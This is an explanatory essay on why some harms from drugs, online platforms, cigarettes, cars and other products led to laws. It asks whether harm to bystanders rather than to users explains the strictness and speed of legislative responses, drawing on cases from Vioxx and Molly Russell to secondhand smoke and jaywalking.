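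After Vioxx drew attention to drug safety, the Act set aside $225 million in fees over five years to monitor it. The Act also let the FDA require companies to carry out plans for managing a drug's risks. But BioCentury's *States' rights trump FDA* (2007) reported that last-minute bargaining cut the penalties for breaking those plans and removed a proposed warning symbol for newly approved drugs.

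One reason for the weaker response is that heart attacks are common, so a family could rarely be sure that Vioxx had caused a particular one. The elixir's victims, by contrast, died of kidney failure within weeks of taking it. Graham tried to convey the scale of the harm from Vioxx by comparing it to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. He also told the senators that the elixir had killed about 100 children, although two-thirds of its victims were adults. Vioxx had no child victim whom people could remember, as the elixir did.

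### Slow responses to large harms

Opioid painkillers killed users for years before Congress passed its first major law on the crisis in 2016 and a broader one in 2018. The FDA approved OxyContin in 1995. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, its maker, pleaded guilty to misleading people about how addictive the drug was, but it stayed on sale. Annual deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017, though illegal fentanyl contributed to some of the later deaths.

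Many of these patients had been misled as badly as anyone who took Vioxx, so a lack of informed consent does not guarantee a quick response. The drugs also relieved severe pain, which made a ban hard to defend. And it was easy to blame people who became addicted for misusing the drugs, much as carmakers blame inattentive drivers.

Antibiotic resistance, by contrast, does great harm to bystanders but has led to little binding law. Each course of antibiotics favors resistant bacteria, which can spread to people who never took the drug. A study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Governments adopted a World Health Organization action plan in 2015 and United Nations declarations in 2016 and 2024, none of which is legally binding. The strictest rules apply to farms. The European Union banned the use of antibiotics to fatten animals in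 2006, while the United States relied largely on manufacturers to give up that use voluntarily.

Antibiotic resistance harms bystanders, but it has not led to especially strict laws. Nobody can trace a fatal infection to the patient or farmer whose antibiotics helped to cause it, and everyone who might need an antibiotic has a reason to oppose limits on them. This supports narrowing the claim that harm to bystanders leads to strict laws to cases where the bystanders can be identified.

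### Does ignorance void consent?

A defender of the bystander hypothesis can argue that the law protects patients for much the same reason that it protects bystanders, because patients don't really consent to the risks of a drug. People can accept a risk only if they know roughly what it is, or know that nobody knows and go ahead anyway. A mother who gave her child a raspberry-flavoured syrup for a sore throat had not agreed to risk kidney failure. She had no way to detect the poison, just as a pedestrian has no way to inspect the brakes of a passing car.

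Choosing a reputable seller, as the *Elmore* judges thought buyers could, did not protect patients from the elixir. A Mississippi doctor named Calhoun prescribed it because it came from what he called a "great and reputable pharmaceutical firm", and six of his patients died. Law uses the economists' idea of a credence good, one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, to explain the wider problem. A patient can tell whether a syrup tastes good, but if she recovers, she can't tell whether the syrup cured her, so she doesn't know which companies to avoid next time.

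Ignorance also helps explain why Congress went beyond warnings, contrary to the form claim. Mill thought the state could require warning labels on poisons, but he objected to demanding a doctor's certificate for every sale. The 1906 drug law was close to his view, since it mainly punished false labels. It failed in 1937 because Massengill didn't know that its product was poisonous. A company can't disclose a danger it has never looked for, so Congress had to make companies check their drugs for dangers. Labels can also fail to change what doctors prescribe. Doctors kept prescribing the high dose of Vioxx after its label changed.

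Patients were ignorant of the danger before Congress acted, so explaining the laws by their ignorance isn't circular. But this explanation predicts more laws than Congress passed. People who took dinitrophenol were just as ignorant, and so are many who buy herbal remedies and nutritional supplements, which Reason Foundation notes have largely escaped the FDA's control. Ignorance explains the kind of protection patients received better than the timing.

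### Patients who wanted less protection

If patients' ignorance justifies the FDA's veto, those who understand that a drug is unproven should be freer to take it. AIDS patients made this argument in the 1980s, when the disease was almost always fatal and waiting for approval could be more dangerous than the drug. In October 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. The agency had already begun giving dying patients easier access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 it started approving some drugs based on early signs of benefit.

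In the same year, Congress created the fees that drug companies pay the FDA for reviews. The Congressional Research Service reports that consumers, as well as manufacturers and the FDA, had wanted faster decisions, and that review times fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months in 1994. But until 1997 the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. The push for speed contributed to the neglect of monitoring that Congress tried to correct after Vioxx.

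Supporters of "right to try" laws went further. A 2018 federal law lets patients with life-threatening illnesses take a drug that has passed only the first stage of human testing, without the FDA's permission. They must have run out of approved treatments, be unable to join a trial and give written informed consent, as space passengers must. Patients as a group did not demand this. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian organisation, drafted the model for the earlier state laws, and many patient groups opposed the federal bill. They objected that it removed safeguards without requiring any company to supply a drug, and that the FDA already granted almost every request for an experimental one.

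### A regulator with a reputation and a bill

Carpenter argues that the FDA owes much of its power to a reputation for protecting patients, which the agency worked to build. In 1937 its officials took reporters with them as they flew around the country seizing bottles, and then argued that no new drug should go on sale without a government licence. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter calls Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide the "most vivid event" in building that reputation.

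This helps explain why 17 American cases of thalidomide injury brought the FDA more new power than tens of thousands of heart attacks linked to Vioxx. In both cases, patients did not know of the danger. But thalidomide made the agency look wise, whereas it had approved and defended Vioxx. Graham testified that a senior manager at the agency dismissed his study as "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

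Congress also had a bill at hand each time: a replacement for the 1906 law in 1937, Kefauver's bill in 1962 and the renewal of the fees in 2007. Without one, a disaster might have produced only hearings. But the first two bills had stalled until people were hurt, and Wardell and Lasagna agree with Peltzman that the 1962 law would probably have failed without thalidomide. A waiting bill also can't explain the most important clause of the 1938 Act, which made companies get approval before selling a drug. Nobody had proposed that until the elixir killed people who had taken it as medicine.

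## Which harms on online platforms have led to laws?

Australia passed a law against violent videos online within three weeks of a massacre in New Zealand. The killing of thousands of Rohingya in Myanmar, after years of hate speech on Facebook, led to no comparable law in the countries that govern the company. The victims in both cases were bystanders, so harm to bystanders alone can't explain why lawmakers responded differently. Laws protecting platforms' users usually took years to pass, and the strictest protect only children.

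### Why victims could not sue

Unlike a patient hurt by a drug, who can usually sue its maker, someone hurt by a post usually can't sue an American platform. This is because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. Congress was reacting to a New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, was responsible for its users' messages because it moderated them. Under that ruling, a company would have been safer from lawsuits if it didn't moderate.

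Courts used Section 230 to block suits by both bystanders and users. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Angry strangers called him every few minutes. A federal appeals court ruled that he couldn't sue AOL, even though he had told the company about the posts. In 2008 another appeals court rejected a suit against MySpace by a girl who had joined the site at 13 by lying about her age. A man she met through the site had sexually assaulted her.

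Section 230 never covered federal crimes, and it doesn't protect a company from claims about its own conduct. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 mph, and the parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding, regardless of what users posted.

This argument about design helps users more than outsiders, because a user can say that the product itself hurt her, while an outsider's injury almost always results from something another person posted or did. In 2015, a white supremacist murdered Clementa Pinckney and eight other people at a church in Charleston. Pinckney's daughter sued, arguing that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the gunman. An appeals court dismissed her suit in 2025, holding that the claim still depended on other people's posts.

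### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, 2,100 of them about depression, self-harm or suicide. In 2022 a coroner found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

Molly Russell's father, Ian, began campaigning publicly in January 2019, and other bereaved parents and children's charities joined him. The government had published plans for internet safety a month before Molly died, but her death became the best-known case behind the Online Safety Act of October 2023. The Act makes platforms keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10%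 of its worldwide revenue.

The bill originally covered legal material that was harmful to adults too. Critics called this censorship, and in November 2022 the government dropped those duties but kept the ones for children. Adults got tools to filter what they see. Parliament therefore protected children from much the same material that it let adults on the same platforms choose to see, which is close to Mill's distinction between children and adults.

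### Five years of American bills

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that for most of the problems it had asked about, more of the girls struggling with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

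Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) five months later. It would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

The House passed its own bill in June 2026, by 267 to 117. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), it would require only "reasonable policies" against harms such as violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales. Most of these are harms that other people do to children online, whereas KOSA also covers harms that may come from using the product itself. The House bill does offer parents controls over features that encourage compulsive use. Its Democratic negotiator, Frank Pallone, described it as a minimum that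 states could exceed. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, objected that it would spare an entire industry from having to design its products safely.

A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA that August, leaving the two chambers with different bills (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In November, senators were trying to attach a narrower measure to the annual defence bill. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

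Bereaved parents have campaigned for American legislation as hard as Ian Russell did in Britain. They face stronger opposition, partly because the First Amendment limits what Congress can do about speech. Mullin (2026), in *The Senate Should Reject KOSA's Privacy Risks*, also objects that KOSA would expand age verification and reduce everyone's privacy. A platform has to find out which users are children before it can treat them differently, so a law that protects young users also subjects adults to age checks.

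### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further than Britain and moved much faster. In May 2024 News Corp's newspapers and a group led by a radio presenter began campaigning to keep younger teenagers off social media. Parents whose children had died joined them. South Australia's premier was already planning a state law. Parliament passed a national minimum age of 16 that November, eight days after the government introduced the bill. More than 100 academics had signed a letter opposing a ban.

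Australia's law took effect in December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and parents can't consent on a child's behalf. Children and parents face no penalty, but companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, a maximum the government plans to double.

The early results of Australia's ban are modest. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) cites figures from the country's online safety regulator showing that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% between December and March. The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

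A University of Newcastle study of 408 teenagers also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13 and fell slightly at 14 and 15, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the teenagers said they had used a fake account. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reported that the government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that some children evade the law, but a drinking age that four in five children ignored would be largely unsuccessful. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have nevertheless moved towards similar laws.

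The ban is evidence against the claim that harm to users leads to warnings and labels. Legislators decided that these users, like drug users, could not judge the risk for themselves.

### Juries before Congress

American courts have acted on harm to young users while Congress has debated it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old who said that social media had hooked her in childhood and damaged her mental health. Because Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. The jury found that negligence by YouTube and by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

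The judge refused a new trial in June. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta and YouTube appealed in July and that the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two more plaintiffs in November during jury selection, which ended the second Los Angeles trial before it began.

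States have won far larger sums. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for children, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A judge later added $567 million to address the harm. In August Meta ended a federal trial over similar claims by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the deal settled claims by 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* lists 29 in the agreement the judge approved. Meta may have had little hope of a friendly jury, since no prospective juror would say during selection that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked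 For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*.

States can also win cases on behalf of users who are not children. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, so the maximum was about $219 billion. The award works out at roughly $570 per violation. It is large mostly because there were so many violations, so its size is weak evidence of anger at Meta.

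Unlike bystanders, users accept a platform's terms of service, which may force them into private arbitration. Zeran, who never agreed to AOL's terms, could at least put his case to a judge. At a Senate hearing in November, Josh Hawley said that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, was using arbitration terms to keep victims of sexual exploitation out of court. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration was not a measure of its safety record. Hawley and Richard Durbin have proposed banning arbitration agreements in cases where a minor was harmed online.

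### Does social media cause the harm?

Legislators in Britain and Australia acted while researchers still disagreed about whether social media damages teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that it does. Depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose in several countries from the early 2010s, when smartphones and social media became common. But other things changed in those years too, including how readily teenagers reported distress and how doctors recorded it.

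Facebook's early history provides stronger evidence. The site opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health about a fifth as much as losing a job does. But the students were young adults using a much simpler website, on computers rather than phones.

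By contrast, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being in surveys of more than 350,000 American and British teenagers. Even that small link may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, as the psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a review of Haidt's book. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

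A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. Suppose social media lowered well-being by a full standard deviation, a large amount, for one teenager in 20 and had no effect on the rest. The average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a survey could easily miss. Kaley's jury had to decide what happened to one person, and Molly Russell's coroner could look at what she had seen. The British duties about suicide and self-harm material don't depend on showing that social media harms teenagers in general. Australia's ban applies to every child under 16, so it depends much more on that disputed claim. The ban's first results measure children's use of the platforms but not their well-being.

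### Trafficking and intimate images

When Section 230 blocked bystanders' lawsuits, they had to persuade Congress to change the law. Traffickers used Backpage, a classified advertising site, to sell girls for sex. The girls were bystanders because they were harmed by the site's users but weren't users themselves. One girl sued in 2010 and lost. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by three more young women and suggested that the remedy was legislation.

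Survivors and mothers then campaigned for an exception to Section 230. Yvonne Ambrose told senators in 2017 about her daughter Desiree, who was murdered at 16 after a trafficker advertised her on Backpage. Senate investigators had found that the company edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that a girl was under age. Large technology companies at first opposed the bill, but their trade association accepted an amended version. In April 2018 Congress removed Section 230's protection against certain trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution.

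The law has been less useful than its supporters hoped. Federal agents used older laws to seize Backpage five days before the president signed the new one. By March 2021 prosecutors had charged the crime it created only once, according to Congress's audit office. Sex workers said that website closures had taken away safer ways to find and screen clients. A law written for people forced into prostitution thus also harmed adults who were using the sites by choice.

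People whose sexual images appeared online without their consent waited longer for a federal law. Holly Jacobs, one of them, began campaigning in 2012, and almost every state eventually passed its own law. A federal bill failed in 2016. In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates, including Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14. Berry's mother spent almost nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

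Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for it, the House passed it 409 to 2, and it became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or faked. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Trade Commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain to the agency if a platform doesn't comply. Victims can't use the Act to sue the platform. A separate bill, which the Senate passed in January 2026 after an outcry over images made with the chatbot Grok, would let them sue over AI-generated images, but Mollenkamp reported that the House had not taken it up.

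### Christchurch and Myanmar

On March 15, 2019, an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, but others copied the video, and Facebook removed 1.5 million copies over the next day.

Australia's parliament passed a law 20 days after the Christchurch attack, with almost no consultation. Under the law, platforms commit a crime if they fail to quickly remove violent material like the gunman's livestream, and can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover. The government pushed the bill through shortly before an election, without a long campaign preceding it. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month, but did not give officials clear powers to order the removal of such videos until November 2021. In the meantime its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, relied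 on the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies.

For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was the whole internet, and soldiers and nationalists used it for years to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. The army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson in August 2017. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 Rohingya in the first month. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators criticised Facebook's response as slow and ineffective. In 2018, the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

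Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for $150 billion in 2021, and a judge dismissed the case without a trial. Congress has passed no law in response. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess whether their systems endanger public security or fundamental rights, but the requirement covers only risks within the Union.

In October 2021, Haugen warned senators about ethnic violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia as well as harm to teenage girls. Her disclosures allow a closer comparison because the evidence of both harms came from the same company and reached Congress at the same time. Senators' best-known response was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill about American children. The hearing's official subject was protecting children, which made such a bill more likely, but senators had chosen that subject.

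### Children, names and parents

The table measures each delay from the event or campaign named in the first column. An earlier starting point would lengthen several of the delays.

| Harm | Victims | Result | Delay | Main campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm material, from Molly Russell's death | Child users | British duties to protect children | Almost 6 years | Bereaved parents, charities |
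| Harm to teenagers, from the Facebook disclosures | Child users | No US federal law | Over 5 years so far | Bereaved parents, Haugen |
| Harm to teenagers, from the 2024 Australian campaign | Child users | Minimum age of 16 | 6 months to pass, 19 to take effect | Newspapers, parents, a state premier |
| Trafficking advertisements, from the 2010 suit | Outsiders, many of them girls | US exception to Section 230, new crime | About 7½ years | Survivors, mothers |
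| Real intimate images, from Jacobs's campaign | Outsiders, mostly women | US crime, 48-hour removal | About 13 years | Adult victims |
| Faked intimate images, from the school cases | Outsiders, girls | The same US law | 19 months | Girls, mothers, the first lady |
| Christchurch video | Outsiders | Australian crime of failing to remove it | 20 days | The Australian government |
| Violence against the Rohingya | Outsiders abroad | No comparable law | Over 9 years so far | Refugees, human rights groups |

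The shortest and longest delays both followed harm to outsiders. Most of the successful campaigns had a child whom the public knew by name, and parents who could speak for her in the country where they wanted a law. The two rows on intimate images suggest how much this can matter. Adult women had asked for a federal law for more than a decade, and Congress passed one 19 months after the pictures of schoolgirls appeared. AI had also made such images much easier to produce, so the girls' age can't be the only reason Congress acted.

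The Rohingya dead included children, and there were many witnesses, but the Rohingya had no votes in the United States or Europe. The Christchurch attack fits this pattern less well, because Australia passed a law in response to an attack in another country without waiting for a campaign. But the killer was an Australian citizen, so Australians were unlikely to see the attack as remote.

KOSA's supporters have had organised parents, victims in every state and children they could name, but the bill still has not become law. Its aims are also harder to write into law than those of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A moderator can usually recognise a nude picture and delete it, and almost nobody defends the person who posted it. No one can so easily identify the feature that made a teenager depressed, and many of the people KOSA would affect are users who like the product as it is.

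## Does it matter who was harmed, once other causes are allowed for?

The platform cases can't isolate the effect of being a bystander, because a Rohingya refugee and a London schoolgirl differ in far more than whether they used Facebook. Cigarettes are a better test because the same product, sold by the same companies, harms both smokers and the people who breathe their smoke. American lawmakers responded to the harm to smokers mostly with warnings, but they responded to the harm to bystanders by banning smoking in shared places.

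### Cigarettes

In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets the next year, and a 1969 Act banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio (Institute of Medicine, *Secondhand Smoke Exposure and Cardiovascular Effects*, 2010), but adults could still smoke almost anywhere.

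Some US states and cities began restricting where people could smoke before anyone had shown that second-hand smoke kills. In 1972 the Surgeon General reported only that a smoky room could cause discomfort and might harm people who were already ill. Arizona restricted smoking in several public places the following year, Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975, and Berkeley, California, limited smoking in restaurants in 1977. Bayer and Colgrove (2002), in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke*, say that activists of the time relied on "suggestive and incomplete evidence".

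Better evidence came in the 1980s. TIME's *Woes in smoke-filled rooms* described a study of 2,100 people in which non-smokers who had worked in smoky places for more than 20 years did about as badly on lung tests as light smokers. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a 14-year study of 91,540 non-smoking wives. Those whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about twice as often as those whose husbands didn't smoke. Critics, some of them paid by tobacco companies, objected that a husband's smoking is a crude measure of how much smoke his wife breathes and that some wives may have smoked secretly.

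The Surgeon General's 1986 report concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. It also found that seating smokers and non-smokers apart in the same air may reduce exposure but doesn't eliminate it. This undermined the usual compromise, the no-smoking section. Many towns quoted the finding in their ordinances, according to the Surgeon General's 2006 report, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke*. Nearly 400 local smoking laws were in force by 1988, when a federal ban on smoking on short domestic flights took effect.

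In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and blamed it for about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Towns increasingly replaced smoking areas with complete bans. In 1993, after more than 110 communities had passed complete bans of some kind, Vermont became the first state to make restaurants smoke-free. By 2009 state or local bans in workplaces, restaurants or bars covered about 70% of Americans.

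Smoking was killing about 400,000 American smokers a year in the 1990s, yet the stricter laws addressed the much smaller harm to non-smokers. Even a later estimate that included heart disease put non-smokers' deaths from secondhand smoke at about 35,000 a year. The Roper Organization, a polling firm, had warned the tobacco industry in 1978 that the public would see harm to smokers and harm to non-smokers differently. "What the smoker does to himself may be his business", it wrote, but what he does to the non-smoker is another matter.

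Bayer and Colgrove argue that health officials wanted to make smoking less acceptable as well as protect non-smokers, and that they emphasized harm to non-smokers because Americans resist openly paternalistic health laws. The plan seems to have worked. A review of 26 studies, cited by the Institute of Medicine, linked completely smoke-free workplaces to a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of people who smoked. If campaigners emphasized harm to non-smokers partly to help smokers, that harm can't be the only cause of the bans. But experienced campaigners evidently thought it was the argument most likely to persuade legislators.

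Harm to bystanders from secondhand smoke did not persuade lawmakers everywhere. New South Wales in Australia still allowed smoking in bars and clubs in 2006, although exposure there was higher than anywhere except the home, according to *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke* (Bryan-Jones and Chapman, 2006). Children who lived with smokers had the least protection. Policymakers interviewed for *Public, private and personal* accepted bans in parks far more readily than bans in homes and cars, and several thought that what people did in their own homes was up to them. In 2006, though, Arkansas banned smoking in cars carrying small children. Legislators' respect for private property limited how far they would go to protect bystanders, including children too young to leave.

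Congress eventually did more to protect smokers themselves. It gave the FDA power over tobacco products in 2009, 45 years after the first Surgeon General's report. In 2019 it raised the minimum age for buying them to 21, but anyone 21 or older can still buy cigarettes.

### Helmets and drink-driving

Congress has threatened to withhold highway money from states to promote both motorcycle helmets and sober driving. It later dropped the threat for helmets but kept it for drink-driving.

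In 1967, a new rule required states to have a helmet law to receive some highway funds. Congress repealed the condition in 1976, mainly because states resented federal orders, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Soon after, 27 legislatures repealed their helmet laws. Motorcyclists' deaths rose 24% the following year. Congress later created new incentives, then repealed them in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* reports that the incentives got states to pass helmet laws and the laws got riders to wear helmets, but that fewer states had a law covering all riders after each repeal. Jones and Bayer, in *Paternalism and its discontents*, count only 20 such states, despite what they call overwhelming evidence that the laws save lives.

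By contrast, Congress has not repealed either of the drink-driving conditions it attached to states' highway money. In 1980 a drunk driver with earlier convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California, and her mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Four years later Congress told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose highway money, and by 1988 every state had done so. Congress used the same threat in 2000 to lower the legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers, and every state had adopted the new limit by 2004.

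Most people who die in drunk-driving crashes are the drunk drivers. Drunk-driving laws therefore save many users, but campaigners won them by speaking for everyone else on the road. This fits the bystander hypothesis, though the fights over drunk driving and motorcycle helmets differed in more than who was harmed. Motorcyclists had clubs, magazines and lobbyists, and they were proud to ride without helmets. Campaigners against drunk driving could point to a dead child whom the public knew by name. Bars and restaurants opposed the lower alcohol limit, but almost nobody would defend drunk driving in public.

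Supporters of helmet laws have argued that a rider's injury also harms other people. When Pennsylvania considered repealing its law, insurers and a hospital group warned that employers, consumers and health care providers would bear the cost of worse crashes, according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. The state let most adult riders go without helmets anyway. The argument was more successful in Britain, where Parliament made helmets compulsory in 1973 and front seat belts in 1983. Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, finds that the cost of road injuries to society helped win the debate over seat belts, as did politicians' willingness to admit that the law was somewhat paternalistic and that this was acceptable.

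Seat belts are also the best evidence against the claim that harm to consenting users leads only to warnings. Every American state except New Hampshire requires adults to wear them. Wearing a belt is very little trouble, which may be why people who dislike the rule have never organised as motorcyclists did against helmet laws.

### How pedestrians became jaywalkers

In the 1920s, motor vehicles killed well over 200,000 Americans, and about three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes safety parades with cars dressed as demons, and monuments that parents dedicated to children killed in the street. Most judges upheld the pedestrian's right to walk in the road, and a safety expert of the time said that juries almost always sided with pedestrians against motorists. Under the bystander hypothesis, this should have led to strict limits on cars.

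In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the city's population, petitioned for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. The motor trade paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one, according to a local newspaper. In a survey published three years later, police chiefs favoured governors by 318 to 161, though most wanted a higher limit.

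Norton argues that the industry learned from the Cincinnati vote to fight over what streets were for. A "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the country, and motorists used "jaywalker" for people who crossed the road wherever they liked. Motor clubs and safety campaigners spread the word. Boy Scouts gave offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horses but was now dangerous. At a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. Many pedestrians were indignant, and one Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by deliberately crossing in the wrong places. But by 1930 the word was in ordinary use, and most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

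The car industry changed the public's idea of who had a right to be in the road, so it did not need to deny that cars killed people. A pedestrian hit where she is thought not to belong seems like someone who took a risk rather than a bystander. Almost a century later, people used the same idea to blame Elaine Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk.

The growing popularity of cars helped the campaign. Americans owned about 8 million cars in 1920 and about 23 million in 1929, so many voters who had been only pedestrians became drivers too. Smoking, by contrast, fell from about 42% of adults in 1965 to 21% in 2005. Harm to bystanders may matter more politically when users are a shrinking minority. That would also explain why the same anger led to limits on smokers but not on drivers.

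### Other reasons why harms lead to laws

Political scientists have several theories of why governments act on some problems and ignore others. These theories give little weight to whether the victim was a user.

John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a proposal needs three things at once, which he pictured as separate streams. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) summarises them. People must see some condition as a problem for government. Specialists must have a solution that seems workable and acceptable. The public mood, interest groups and the party in power must also be favourable. Policy entrepreneurs, who may be officials or campaigners, try to bring the three together while they have the chance. This explains why an existing bill mattered so much to drug laws. It also suggests why a regulator that already has the power to act, such as California's DMV, can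 respond in weeks, because it doesn't have to assemble a majority first.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, sudden harms that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He found that a disaster changes policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use it. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed a law 17 months later. Second-hand smoke never had such an event, and policy on it changed more slowly, through scientific reports and patient local campaigning.

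James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that if a few companies would bear most of a rule's cost and millions of people would each gain a little, the companies have far more reason to organise. The rule will probably fail unless a scandal or a skilled campaigner rouses the public. By this reasoning, bystanders start at a disadvantage because they are often strangers to one another, while users who like a product have its maker as an ally. Non-smokers' groups partly overcame this by working through city councils. The chairman of Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company, admitted in 1986 that the industry had a reasonably good record of defeating state restrictions but a less encouraging one in cities and counties. The industry then persuaded many states to forbid local laws stricter than their own.

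People also respond more to an individual victim than to statistics. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. This effect doesn't depend on whether the victim used a product, and it helps to explain the success of campaigns for both Molly Russell and Cari Lightner.

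A clear link between the product and the injury also helps, as the difference between the elixir and Vioxx suggests. But bystanders may need to recognise their exposure more than they need to trace their injury. No one could name any of the 3,000 non-smokers in the EPA's estimate, and strict laws followed anyway. A diner can see and smell the smoke and point to the smoker, even if she will never know whether it gave her cancer. People exposed to resistant bacteria can't detect their exposure or its source in this way.

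Concealment probably matters as well, but, as in the Cruise case, its effect is hard to separate from that of the harm itself.

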